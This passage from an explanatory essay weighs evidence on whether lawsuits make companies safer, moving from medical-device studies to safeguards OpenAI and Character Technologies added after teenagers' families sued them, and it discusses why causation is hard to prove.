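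Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared to be safer than earlier ones, because their adverse event reports were less likely to involve deaths or injuries. This is the closest available evidence that lawsuits lead firms to prevent harm. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of a lawsuit depends heavily on whom victims sue. Suing a distant supplier drove it out of the market, while suing the maker mostly delayed new products and seems to have made them safer.

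Lawsuits also depended on what the public could find out. For twenty years, American regulators kept adverse event reports for about a hundred types of device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo used it to show that public information about injuries significantly affects whether people sue. If the same is true of AI, liability will do little to discourage harms that firms can keep secret.

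These results may not apply to AI, because device makers need a regulator's permission to sell many of their products and AI developers mostly don't. A company can also change a chatbot in days, so a lawsuit might make AI safer much sooner, or the company might change it again once the publicity has passed.

### Whether lawsuits have changed AI companies' safeguards

AI companies have added safeguards after people sued them. The Raine family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI admitted in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. Character Technologies announced new safety measures in the week that Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. A year later, it said it would stop users under eighteen from having open-ended conversations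 with its characters.

It is much harder to show that the lawsuits caused these changes. OpenAI can't have planned its parental controls on the day the Raines sued, although the lawsuit may have affected when it announced or released them. Character Technologies said in 2024 that it had been investing in safety for six months. When it restricted younger users in 2025, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered both companies to explain how they protected children from harm by their chatbots, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

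The content of the changes is better evidence than their timing. Garcia and the Raines complained about harm to teenagers, and the companies added protections for teenagers. But the regulators and journalists were asking about the same harm, partly because the lawsuits had drawn their attention to it. A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour through publicity and new laws even if the company never expects to lose in court.

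A convincing study would compare companies that people sued with similar companies that nobody sued, and check whether the safeguards reduced harm. That will be difficult, because there are only a few large chatbot companies and they all watch the same cases. Since both companies offered their own models directly to the public, these changes also don't show whether a developer would fix its model because a patient had sued a clinic.
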